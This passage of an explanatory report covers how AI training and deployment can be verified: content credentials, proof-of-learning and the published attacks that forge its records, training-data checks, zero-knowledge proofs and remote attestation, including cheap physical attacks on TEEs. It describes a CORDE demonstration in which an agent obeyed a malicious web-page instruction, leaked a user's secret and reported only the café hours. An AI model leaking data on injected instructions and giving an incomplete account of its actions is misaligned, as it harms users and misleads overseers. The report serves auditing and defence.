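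California's AB 853, as signed in October 2025, applies from 1 January 2027 to social networks, search engines, and file-sharing and mass-messaging services with more than two million monthly users. These platforms must check content for provenance data in widely adopted formats, tell users when the data reliably shows that AI or a camera produced the content, and let users inspect the data. They also may not knowingly remove the data if they can feasibly keep it.

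If a platform recompresses a picture, the hash will no longer match, even if the platform keeps the credential data. The platform could solve this by signing a new manifest that lists the uploaded file as an ingredient.

Camera and phone makers have another year to comply. Devices that they first produce for sale in California from 1 January 2028 must record the maker, the model and the time of capture in each file by default, though users can opt out. Signed photographs could become common as people replace their phones. But the law doesn't require platforms to warn users about files without any record, such as an unsigned video.

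### Compared with web certificates

| | Web certificates | Content credentials |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate identifies | A domain | Usually a camera model or program |
| Who has the signing equipment | A certificate authority | Anyone who buys the camera |
| Who enforces the rules | Browser makers | C2PA for its trust list, and California for platforms from 2027 |
| What happens to an unsigned item | The browser shows a warning | Most apps show it as normal |
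| Who looks for false signatures | Domain owners, using public logs | Nobody in particular |
| What happens after a signer fails | Browser makers block it | Some checkers go on accepting its signatures |

California's law may improve enforcement, and C2PA could make revocation checks compulsory. Monitoring will be much harder to copy. C2PA doesn't require a public log of signed photographs, and such a log could expose what photographers were working on. It also wouldn't have helped Nikon much, because the pug image would have appeared as another valid entry from a genuine Z6III. Nikon doesn't know what its customers photograph, and it learned of the flaw only because Horshack chose to publish it.

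Who owns the equipment is a more serious difference. DigiNotar's intruder had to break into a guarded network, while Horshack had bought his signing machine and could experiment with it at home for as long as he liked. An AI laboratory that signs its own model files can guard its key, as a certificate authority does. But if a chip in a developer's data centre signs reports about the developer's own training runs, the developer has possession of the chip and the most reason to make it sign false reports.

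## Whether a training run can be proved

Fenwick AI, an invented company, can't show from its log that its finished weights came from the training data it listed. For that it would need a proof of training, which is evidence that ties a set of weights to the data, code and settings that produced them. Fenwick could train on a platform that writes the record for it, let an inspector repeat part of the run, or prove mathematically that it did the calculations.

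### Letting a platform write the record

The *AIBoMGen* platform runs the training job on the developer's behalf. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and some settings, but can't run any code on the machine. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the input and output files, and signs the list of hashes. Anyone with the platform's public key can then check whether a dataset or model file matches the signed list.

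Writing the record took about 0.4 seconds on a PC with a consumer graphics card, whether the training had taken 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Bigger files take longer to hash, but even half an hour of hashing would add little to weeks of training.

The platform's main drawback is that it accepts only pre-approved jobs in TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning program. It has this restriction because a developer who could run their own code could also falsify the record. Leading AI companies can't use the platform, because they write their own training software and change it constantly.

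The record is also only as trustworthy as whoever runs the platform. *AIBoMGen* suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. In the prototype, one key signs every record, so anyone who stole it could forge records for all the platform's users. Someone who broke out of the container could corrupt the training and still get a valid signature.

A large developer would more likely run its own pipeline and sign its own claims, as the scheme from Tan and colleagues allows. But if Fenwick controls the pipeline, it can feed the pipeline a false list of data. Signed reports from the chips could make this harder, if the owner can't tamper with the chips. Otherwise an inspector has to check the training itself.

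### Proof-of-learning

Nobody can afford to repeat every training run in full. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed repeating only parts of a run, mainly to settle disputes over who owns a model. If a thief copies a model and claims to have trained it, only the real owner should have a record of how the weights developed.

A model starts with random weights. At each step, the training software takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the model's errors. It then moves the weights a little in that direction:

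Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η gₜ

where Wₜ is the weights after step t, gₜ is the gradient and η is the learning rate, a setting that controls how far the weights move.

Proof-of-learning has five stages:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint of the weights every k steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, their hashes, and settings such as the learning rate.
2. The developer encrypts this record so that only the checker can read it, then signs and publishes it with a timestamp.
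3. The checker runs a statistical test to see whether the first checkpoint looks random. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs a record of its own.
4. The checker measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, and selects the largest moves from each pass through the data.
5. For each selected move, the checker loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k steps with the recorded batches, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. The move passes if the distance between them is no more than a tolerance, δ.

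The checker picks the largest weight changes in the record because a thief has only the final weights and must connect them to a random start. A sudden jump between the two would be among the largest changes.

If each pass through the data has S steps and the checker repeats Q moves of k steps each per pass, the check takes Qk/S of the computation used in the original training. With S = 1,000, k = 50 and Q = 2, that is 10%. Developers save checkpoints anyway, but keeping them all takes a lot of space. A thousand copies of a model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fill 800,000 gigabytes.

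Jia and colleagues argued that faking a record would take a thief at least as much work as training the model honestly. They supported this with analysis and experiments but had no general proof.

### Why honest runs don't match

The checker needs a tolerance because two computers can follow the same instructions and get slightly different weights. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

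A graphics chip (GPU) may split a long sum across thousands of lanes and combine the partial results in its own order, while an ordinary processor adds the numbers one after another. Training programs also run quick speed tests and pick the fastest method, so the order can change from one run to the next even on the same chip.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, repeated training steps of a small model that reads handwritten digits and compared the resulting weights. The weights differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same GPU and about 10⁻⁷ on a different one. Turning off the speed tests removed the difference on the same GPU but raised it to about 10⁻⁶ between the two GPUs.

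An inspector who set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ after testing their own machine would therefore reject an honest developer who had used the other machine. If they set it much higher to avoid this, a dishonest developer would have more room to cheat.

### How researchers faked the records

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, showed how to exploit the tolerance δ. Their forger starts with the stolen final weights, invents a random-looking first checkpoint, and places fake checkpoints between the two, so close together that each gap is smaller than δ. The forger then alters the training images, too slightly for a person to notice, until training on them hardly changes the model. When the checker repeats a segment, the weights stay almost where they started, which is close enough to the next fake checkpoint to pass.

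In the tests, an honest run needed 78,000 gradient calculations. A fake needed about 31 per step, so one with 1,500 steps needed about 46,500. The fake record also passed when the forger used images that the real trainer had never used, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check training data.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, objected that this attack needed lax checking, with a long gap between checkpoints and a tolerance that let the weights differ by 10%. When they cut both the gap and the tolerance to a tenth of their original values in one test, the attack failed.

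They then found an attack that requires no training and takes much less computation. The forger draws a straight line from a random start to the stolen weights and marks closely spaced points along it as checkpoints. The forger then records a learning rate close to zero and can list any data. Suppose the points are 0.001 apart and the tolerance is 0.008. When the checker repeats a segment with the tiny learning rate, the weights move by perhaps 0.00001, so they end up about 0.001 from the next checkpoint, well within the tolerance. The attack passed even when the checker repeated every segment.

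A second attack exploited the rule of checking the largest moves. A forger who knows that the checker will repeat the five largest moves in each pass can do five pieces of genuine training with a high learning rate and invent the rest. The checker then repeats only the genuine pieces.

A fairly simple remedy for the straight-line attack is to compare the error with the size of the move. In the example, the error is about 100 times as large as the move that the checker reproduced, so the segment should fail. Fang and colleagues report that a tolerance of this kind stopped all the attacks known at the time. But they couldn't prove that it would stop new ones, because nobody has an exact theory of how rounding errors develop during training. It is also unknown whether someone with the final weights could find a genuine path to them with less computation than training takes. Jia and several other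 inventors of proof-of-learning took part in this work, which makes its pessimistic conclusions more convincing.

### Checking the training data

A dishonest developer is harder to catch than a thief, because a thief wants to avoid the cost of training, while the developer has already trained the model and may be willing to spend as much again to hide what it used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) designed the checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* to catch such a developer. The developer gives the checker a training transcript containing the data, code and saved checkpoints.

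Their best idea is to let the data determine the random choices in training. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a number r of its choice, and hashes the result:

s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r )

The seed s then fixes both the starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer later removes one book from the list, s and the order of the other documents change completely, so the false list no longer fits the checkpoints. The developer also can't design examples that push the weights in a convenient direction, because it has to choose the data before it knows the order.

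Their other check relies on memory. A language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. To measure this, the checker uses the model's loss, a score that is higher when it predicts badly:

memorisation = average loss on unseen texts − loss on this text

If the transcript is genuine, the model's memorisation of each batch of documents should peak at the first checkpoint after it trains on that batch. Invented checkpoints don't show this pattern. In experiments with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), the checker could expose checkpoints faked by straight-line interpolation by testing 1% of the documents. The pattern also appeared in models with up to a billion parameters, and was clearer in larger models.

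These checks take about 1.3% as much compute as the training, plus the compute needed to rerun any suspicious segments. They can also catch a developer that claims to have used more data than it did, because the model won't have memorized documents it wasn't trained on.

Secret additions are harder to find. The checker can't test the model's memory of a document without knowing that the document exists. When Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code to one segment, the weights moved unusually far, and rerunning the segment didn't reproduce them. But they acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, so their method can't yet detect a copyright violation or a planted backdoor. A developer might also hide an addition by secretly lowering the learning rate for that segment.

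The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts at a task. The model produces this data during training, so the developer can't hash it in advance. This is a major gap because reinforcement learning is now a normal part of training chatbots and agents.

The checker also has to see the data, weights and code, and needs suitable hardware to repeat the training. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the work in a secure data centre that both parties trust. If the developer's hardware is too specialised or expensive to copy, the checker could ask the developer to repeat one segment and save more checkpoints within it. The checker could then pick one of the resulting shorter segments and make the same request, continuing until a segment is small enough for the checker to repeat independently.

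### Swapping out the disputed example

A developer that wants to deny training on a private medical photograph can search for another image that would have changed the weights in almost the same way, and put that image in the training transcript instead. Researchers call this data forging. If it works, the false transcript can pass for proof that the developer never used the photograph.

Suliman and colleagues found that the published forging methods are usually easy to detect. At ordinary precision, replacing a whole batch produced an error at least 10,000 times larger than the differences between honest runs. With bfloat16, a less precise number format that speeds up training, the error was still about 100 times larger. In theory, many different batches could produce the same gradient, but finding one made up of valid images seems very difficult.

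The forgers did much better when they had to replace only one example in a batch of 100 and the model used bfloat16. The error was then sometimes no larger than the difference between two honest runs. This is a problem because disputes are often about a single photograph or book. Forgery is easiest when the model already handles the example well, since the example then hardly affects the weights.

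A forger has to succeed every time the example appears, and the error varied enormously during training. This protects image models, which may train on the same picture 200 times, more than language models, which often train on a document only once. The largest model in these tests had fewer than six million parameters, so the results are only a rough guide to large language models.

The seed from Choi and colleagues is a better defence than a tight tolerance. A developer that swaps one example changes the seed, and so the order of the whole dataset. The defence works only if the developer used such a seed from the start, so it can't settle disputes about existing models.

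### Making the numbers match exactly

Since 2024, researchers have tried to remove the need for a tolerance. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by Srivastava and colleagues to round intermediate results during training, so that small differences don't build up. If one machine gets 0.12341 and another gets 0.12342, both round to 0.1234. But 0.12344 and 0.12346 also differ only slightly, and they round to 0.1234 and 0.1235, so a rounding scheme has to deal with results near a boundary.

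*OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism, where a run gives the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, where different machines give results identical to the last bit. The "deterministic mode" in most training programs provides only determinism. The Open-1B project's software lets anyone audit any step of the model's pretraining on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple's chips.

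Requiring an exact match rules out a straight-line fake or a nearly matching batch, and lets the checker compare hashes instead of measuring distances. However, the developer has to plan for this before training starts, and the checker still needs access to the data. The checker may also miss some false steps unless it repeats every step.

### The odds of catching a lie

Suppose a developer divides its run into 1,000 segments, 10 of which are false, and an inspector repeats 100 segments at random. The inspector misses the lie only if all 10 false segments are among the 900 that nobody repeats. The chance of catching at least one is

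1 − (900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991) ≈ 0.65

If only one segment is false, the inspector has a 10% chance of catching the developer. To raise that chance to 95%, the inspector would have to repeat 95% of the run. If 10 segments were false, repeating about 26% would be enough.

These figures assume that the inspector always recognises a false segment after repeating it. If the tolerance is so loose that half of the false segments pass, the chance of catching a developer with 10 false segments falls from 65% to about 40%. The inspector must also choose the segments, ideally by public lottery, after the developer has committed to every checkpoint. Otherwise the developer could make only the segments it expected the inspector to choose genuine, as Fang's forger did.

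A 65% chance of exposure may deter a company that would lose its licence, but a 10% chance probably won't deter one that expects to save a billion dollars. A developer with one embarrassing dataset can put it all in one segment to lower the chance of exposure.

Large lies are much easier to catch. If a developer claims a tenth of the computing power it used, nearly every segment of its transcript will be false. If 900 of 1,000 segments are false, re-running five at random will almost certainly expose the lie. Partial re-running is therefore a good way to check whether a declared run stayed below a computing threshold, but a poor way to check whether it included a particular book. It also can't detect a separate run that the developer left out of its records.

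### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could avoid both the tolerance and the sampling. The developer's software turns the calculation into equations over whole numbers, then produces a short proof that the developer has secret values satisfying all of them. The checker can verify the proof without repeating the calculation or seeing the weights and data.

The difficulty is that such proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several such systems, including Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024), which proves that each training step followed the rules. Kaizen needs 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, to prove a single step for an image model with 10.1 million parameters. The GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues tested had 18,000 steps. GPT-2 is 12 times larger than the image model, but even if they were the same size, proving those steps one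 after another would take Kaizen about 184 days.

Fine-tuning may be more manageable, because developers often adjust only a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs that take 17 to 31 seconds per step, so a thousand steps would take less than nine hours. These figures deserve some caution, because the paper also contains long passages about Wi-Fi sensing that have little to do with its method.

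Liang and colleagues give a much more impressive figure for their own system, 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. But it would be a mistake to see this as a faster Kaizen, because it proves something else:

1. The auditor chooses how to score the model and which scores are acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
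4. The developer runs the model and proves that the committed weights produced the stated score.

The proof therefore covers one test of a finished model, not its training. It would be just as valid if the developer had used pirated books or ten times the declared computing power. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this, although they call their system a "proof of training".

The 131 seconds is also an estimate. It comes from timing the main operations separately on artificial data, with a test text of 512 tokens, and adding up the results. Committing to the weights takes longer. It would take about half an hour for a 13-billion-parameter model, at the measured rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, but the developer has to do this only once. The checker can verify the proof in less than half a second.

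This would still solve one of Fenwick's problems. Because Fenwick would have to commit to its model before it saw the questions, it couldn't train the model on them. It also couldn't run the test ten times and report the best score, since the proof fixes the score for those weights and questions. An auditor could use the same method to check for toxic answers or a gap in the model's performance between two groups of people, without seeing the weights.

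### Proving that something didn't happen

A developer that wants to show it didn't train on a particular novel has to account for everything it did train on. If the record starts from random weights and every step matches exactly, the final weights came from the listed data and nothing else, but the developer could have trained on the novel in any segment that wasn't checked.

Many companies start with another developer's model and train it further, so the record also has to cover the earlier training. Otherwise, a company could document its own work perfectly and still not know whether the original developer used the novel. Jia and colleagues would require a proof for each earlier model in the chain, but a developer that kept no transcript can't supply one now.

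The novelist knows what to look for, which gives her an advantage over an ordinary inspector. With access to the checkpoints, an expert could measure how well each one predicts her novel compared with similar unpublished novels. A sudden relative improvement between two checkpoints would suggest that the developer trained on her book at that point. Choi and colleagues tested for this kind of memory using data the developer had declared, but the same measurement should also help detect a specific book the developer had not declared.

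If only the final model is available, the proof from Liang and colleagues could show how well the model predicts a passage. They suggest treating an unusually low loss as a sign of memorisation. But the model may predict a famous passage well because hundreds of websites quote it, and it may predict an obscure one poorly even after training on it. The test can therefore support a claim that the developer trained on a particular text, but it can't prove that the developer didn't.

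#### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The technique is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

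Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed American official said the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

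Even a complete list of training data might not settle such a dispute, because a hash doesn't show who wrote a text. An investigator could search the data for Claude's watermark, but people post many of Claude's answers online, so a developer could collect thousands of them without using Anthropic's service. Rewriting the answers could also weaken the watermark. And a developer can use a rival's model to score its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning, in which case the rival's text may never enter the training data.

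The American companies can collect some evidence themselves by logging the answers they send to suspicious accounts. A neutral laboratory could then test whether the accused company's model predicts those answers much better than similar answers that were never sent. A large difference would be strong evidence of distillation, but a small one would prove little, because models gradually forget individual texts. The accused company would have to give the laboratory access to its model or prove its model's prediction scores in zero knowledge.

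An honest developer currently has no practical way to prove that it didn't distil a rival's model. A regulator that treated the lack of proof as evidence of guilt would condemn honest and dishonest developers alike. The accuser should have to supply the evidence of distillation, at least until developers can keep exact transcripts that cover reinforcement learning.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it can prove | Cost | Largest scale shown | Known weakness |
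|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record (*AIBoMGen*) | The platform reports that it ran this job on these files | About 0.4 seconds per job | Small TensorFlow jobs on one PC | The platform, or a thief with its key, can sign a false record |
| Proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues) | Repeating selected steps gives roughly the recorded weights | The selected share of the training | Image models trained on 50,000 small pictures | Forgers can exploit the tolerance and the choice of steps |
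| Training-data checks (Choi and colleagues) | The declared data broadly fits the checkpoints | About 1.3% of the training, plus repeated segments | Language models with up to 1 billion parameters | Misses small additions and doesn't cover reinforcement learning |
| Exact re-running (*OPEN-1B*) | A repeated step gives exactly the recorded weights | The repeated share of the training | The pretraining of Open-1B | False steps can escape unless the checker repeats them all |
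| Zero-knowledge proof of training (Kaizen) | Every proved step followed the training rules | About 15 minutes per step | An image model with 10.1 million parameters | Far too slow for large models |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | A committed model gets a stated score on texts chosen afterwards | 131 seconds, plus about half an hour to commit | 13 billion parameters, estimated from separate operations | Doesn't show how the developer trained the model |

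## Whether a deployed model can be attested

Most of Fenwick AI's customers care more about whether the model answering them is the one that passed the safety test than about how Fenwick trained it. Fenwick can identify the tested model by signing its files, but it is much harder to show that a server in its data centre has loaded those files and runs them without hidden changes.

### Signing a model's files

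Besides its weights, a model usually includes configuration files and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. Changing any of these files can change the model's answers, so a signature on the weights alone isn't enough. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation that covers them all. The signer's software hashes each file, lists the hashes and signs the list. The signature goes in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.

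The format accepts a company's own certificates, a key with no certificate, or Sigstore's short-lived keys. Buyers should check which a publisher used, because a key with no certificate doesn't show who holds it. With Sigstore, the certificate can name the automated job that produced the model instead of an employee. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a company can watch Sigstore's public log for models that a rogue insider releases in the company's name.

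Engineers from Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and IBM contributed to the format, but few publishers on Hugging Face signed their models when Meiklejohn and colleagues checked. Sigstore's developers hope to change that by having training programs sign a model automatically when saving it.

Signing works well for people who download a model, because they can hash their own copy. A chatbot's customers have no copy, so a signature can't show them which model is answering.

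### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation uses a signing key inside the server's processor instead of one that the developer holds. The processor runs the service in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the machine's administrators shouldn't be able to read or alter. A typical check has six steps:

1. The chip maker puts a secret key in each processor and issues a certificate for it.
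2. As the protected area starts, the hardware or software already running there hashes each new piece of software before running it.
3. The customer's device sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The processor signs a report containing the software's hashes, the random number and a public key. The matching private key exists only inside the protected area.
5. The device checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker and that the maker hasn't revoked the certificate. It then compares the hashes with the values it expects.
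6. The device encrypts its request with the public key from the report.

The hashes can be combined into a single value, called a measurement. Each new piece of software updates it:

Mₙ = H( Mₙ₋₁ ‖ H(new piece) )

If anyone adds, removes or reorders a piece, the final measurement changes.

The random number prevents Fenwick from reusing last month's report. Encrypting the request to the key in the report is just as important, because otherwise Fenwick could show a customer a genuine report from one server and send the customer's questions to another.

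A GPU has to be attested separately from the main processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the process on NVIDIA's H100. Software in the main processor's protected area requests a signed report from the GPU and compares the report's 64 records with NVIDIA's list of allowed values. It also checks with NVIDIA whether any of the certificates have been revoked. This shows that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, but it doesn't identify the AI model running on it.

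One way to connect the model to the report is with a loader, a program that hashes the weights and runs them only if the hash is on its list. The processor's report identifies the loader, and the loader's code determines which weights can run, so customers need to read that code or rely on an auditor who has. They also need a trustworthy source for the loader's expected measurement.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

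Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company records the measurements of each software release in an append-only log and publishes the software for researchers to examine. An iPhone encrypts its request only to servers whose measurements match a release in the log. Chrome similarly refuses websites whose certificates lack proof of logging. In both cases the device enforces the rule, so its owner doesn't have to check anything.

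Apple also left remote login and general-purpose logging out of the servers, so its staff can't use them to read requests during an outage.

Apple promised to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates become available. A harmful release could handle requests for weeks before outsiders could examine it, but Apple couldn't later remove it from the log unnoticed. A server can also run exactly the logged code and still be insecure. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Apple paid a researcher $150,000 for finding a flaw in PCC's published software.

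Apple also makes it difficult to single out a particular user. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and the system that selects servers has no information about who sent the request. Apple designed this for privacy, but it would also help inspectors. If Fenwick couldn't tell which requests came from an inspector, it couldn't send those requests to a safer model unless it recognised the test questions.

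In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation there relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. Stealing one vendor's key therefore shouldn't be enough to fake an acceptable report. Apple also keeps an append-only list of all the Google hardware in the service. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google developed the hosting software as open source so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer and publish an updated security guide later in the year.

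Google offered less evidence with the first release of its own service, Private AI Compute. It relied on an outside auditor's review of the design and planned to add more attestation later.

PCC provides much better evidence about privacy than about the model. Apple protects the model's files from tampering in the same way as the code, but it promised to publish only the operating system, applications and other programs, not the weights. An iPhone can confirm that a server runs a logged release, but not that its model passed a particular safety test. For that, Apple would also need to log a hash of the tested weights and publish code that rejects any others. PCC also deletes each request after answering it, which protects users but leaves inspectors with no record to examine.

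### What the protection costs

Developers can't reasonably refuse attestation on the grounds that it makes answers much slower. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with protection on and off on a server with eight B200 GPUs.

| Job | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Answering on one GPU, with improved software | Under 1% of speed |
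| Answering on four GPUs | About 1.5% of speed |
| Answering on eight GPUs | About 3% of speed |
| Short answers on eight GPUs | About 14% of speed |
| Answering on one GPU, with standard software | 34–39% of speed |
| Training on eight GPUs, with 16-bit numbers | 10–13% more time |
| Training on eight GPUs, with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time |

Most of the cost comes from communication. The main processor sends the GPU many small instructions, and protection adds about 12 microseconds to each. One model needed about 185 instructions for each step of its answer, which adds

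185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

to a step that otherwise took 4.5 ms. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay. When several GPUs work together, encrypting the traffic between them adds a further cost that better software can reduce but not eliminate.

Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange so much data. At the rates in the table, a 90-day run with 16-bit numbers would take about 100 days.

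Both researchers work at Confidential.ai and may have an interest in showing that protection causes little slowdown, but they also report the configurations where the slowdown is large. Using eight protected GPUs together is an important advance, because Gu and colleagues could protect only one at a time on their H100 machine. The new tests measured speed but not security, and they didn't include the time attestation takes.

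They also used only one server. Protected GPUs can't use the fast direct connections that normally link GPUs in different servers, so their data takes a slower route through the main processors. Large training runs use many servers and could slow down much more than the runs in the table. A new hardware standard, TDISP, could remove the need for this slower route, but the test machine didn't support it.

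### When the suspect owns the machine

Companies mostly use TEEs to protect a model and its users' data from whoever runs the computers. In its paper on confidential inference, Anthropic treats the model's owner, the data's owner and the service provider as separate parties. But a frontier developer may own both the model and the computers. A regulator that suspects the developer of cheating then has to rely on a report from a chip in the developer's own building.

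Chip makers anticipate some attacks by a machine's owner. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA designed its protections assuming that an attacker may control the operating system, intercept traffic to the GPU, replace firmware or remove the GPU from the machine. The protections don't cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its wiring.

Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in the defenses against attacks that NVIDIA does try to prevent. The contents of commands to the GPU were encrypted, but much of the information about them wasn't. A machine's owner could potentially repeat, reorder or omit commands. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. Outsiders can't fully assess the system because much of its design is secret.

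Some physical attacks are cheap. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM, an attack that worked against Intel and AMD protections on machines with DDR4 memory and used a device costing about $50. That year, a group that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, which worked on newer DDR5 memory and used equipment costing less than $1,000. The group recovered keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key could sign a report for software that the machine had never loaded.

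Intel and AMD replied that their products don't aim to resist this kind of physical attack. That limit is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company to guard its buildings, but it is a serious problem for a regulator, because the developer under suspicion decides who enters the building. An attack on the main processor alone can also undermine the GPU's protection, since the software that checks the GPU runs on that processor.

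Apple tries to make physical tampering harder. It takes high-resolution images of a server's components before sealing it, and checks the server again when it reaches the data centre. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process. The accounting firm Ernst & Young also examined Apple's controls over how it prepares the servers, according to Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). These precautions would help against an intruder or a disloyal employee, but they provide less assurance against Apple itself, which approves the software, runs the log and makes the phones that check it.

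A regulator would get better evidence if a different company owned the building and two unrelated chip makers had to confirm each report. A list of approved hardware would also help. If Fenwick extracted one processor's key and used it to sign reports for a thousand unprotected servers, that processor would appear to handle far more requests than it could. Customers would notice this only if they compared the keys they had received. None of these measures would help if Fenwick served some customers from machines outside the attested system and those customers didn't demand a report.

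### Changes around the same weights

A developer can change a chatbot considerably without changing its weights. Fenwick could add a hidden instruction to recommend its business partners' products, or turn off a safety filter after the test, and the hash of the weights would stay the same.

Remote attestation can detect some of these changes if the measurement includes the service's settings. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* describes a system in which attestation covers the software packages, the commands that start them and the storage they can use. Anything the service fetches later needs a separate check.

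| Change | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction added to every request | Attested code that accepts only instructions with a logged hash |
| A small file of extra weights | A loader that hashes every weights file |
| A safety filter turned off | A measurement that includes the filter's settings |
| Some requests sent to a cheaper model | Attested code that can't forward requests |
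| Altered web pages given to the model | A record of what the service retrieved |

Logging a hash of the instruction would let Fenwick keep the wording secret while committing to it. But Fenwick might change the instruction every week, and each new version could affect the model's safety. A log can easily hold 52 entries a year, but safety testers may struggle to repeat their work for each one. Fenwick could give testers the instruction in confidence and let them decide which changes need a new test.

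### Repeating an answer

An inspector can also check a service without relying on the developer's chips, by running the declared model on the same request and comparing the answers. This works only if the service gives repeatable answers.

Turning off the random choice of words doesn't always make a model repeat the same answer to the same prompt. A server processes several users' requests together, and the combination can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences, like those between two training runs. If two words are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different.

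A "batch-invariant" mode prevents other people's requests from affecting the calculation. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* used this mode with the open model Qwen3-32B and turned off random word choice. It ran an AI agent through 723 tasks twice, once with its disclosure system and once without. The agent's model requests, tool use and final responses matched on every task, even though tasks averaged about 18 tool calls. The experiment did not test inspection. Both runs used the same type of GPU, so an inspector with different hardware might not get matching answers.

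Suppose Fenwick secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests, and its answers always differ from the declared model's. An inspector who repeats 300 randomly chosen requests has a good chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The comparison can also expose a hidden instruction, because the inspector uses only declared instructions. But if the hidden instruction affects only questions about one politician, and these make up one request in 100,000, the same 300 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it. The inspector should therefore also choose some questions on sensitive subjects.

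The inspector needs access to the weights, which Fenwick will want to keep secret. The inspector could run the comparison in a secure facility, or wait until Fenwick releases the model from escrow, as Tang proposes. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the comparison. The inspector also needs real requests, used with the customers' permission, or test requests that Fenwick can't distinguish from real ones.

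### Recording what leaves a private service

Keeping conversations private from the developer also makes it harder for safety staff to investigate misuse. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, from November 2026, proposes a compromise called CORDE. Users' data stays inside the protected area by default. Before sending any of it out, the software must record the exact contents, recipient and reason in a log the user can read, and if it can't record them, it doesn't send the data.

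In a demonstration, a user told an AI agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. A web page contained a malicious instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent obeyed, but mentioned only the opening hours in its answer. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the log showed the user exactly what the agent had sent. A second agent inside the protected area then investigated and sent the developer a report that didn't reveal the secret. The software logged that report too.

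This added 0.44% to the average time for a task. The researchers compared 13,402 tool requests with the log and found a matching entry for each one. The log runs in its own TEE with its own key to prevent the developer from showing users a different log. Before sending any data, the user's software checks that the service writes to the log with that key.

CORDE assumes that a developer won't cheat in ways that leave visible evidence. For example, the developer could log a message in a code only it can read, and users would see that something had left the service but couldn't read it. This assumption is reasonable for a company that depends on its customers' trust, but less so for one that expects to profit more from the data than it would lose from the scandal. CORDE also relies on TEE hardware, so a physical attack could defeat it.

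A similar log could help a regulator supervise a private chatbot. For instance, the service could report how often people asked for help with weapons, and users could see exactly what it disclosed about them. The regulator would still have to check that the service counted those requests correctly.

### Proofs about the attested code

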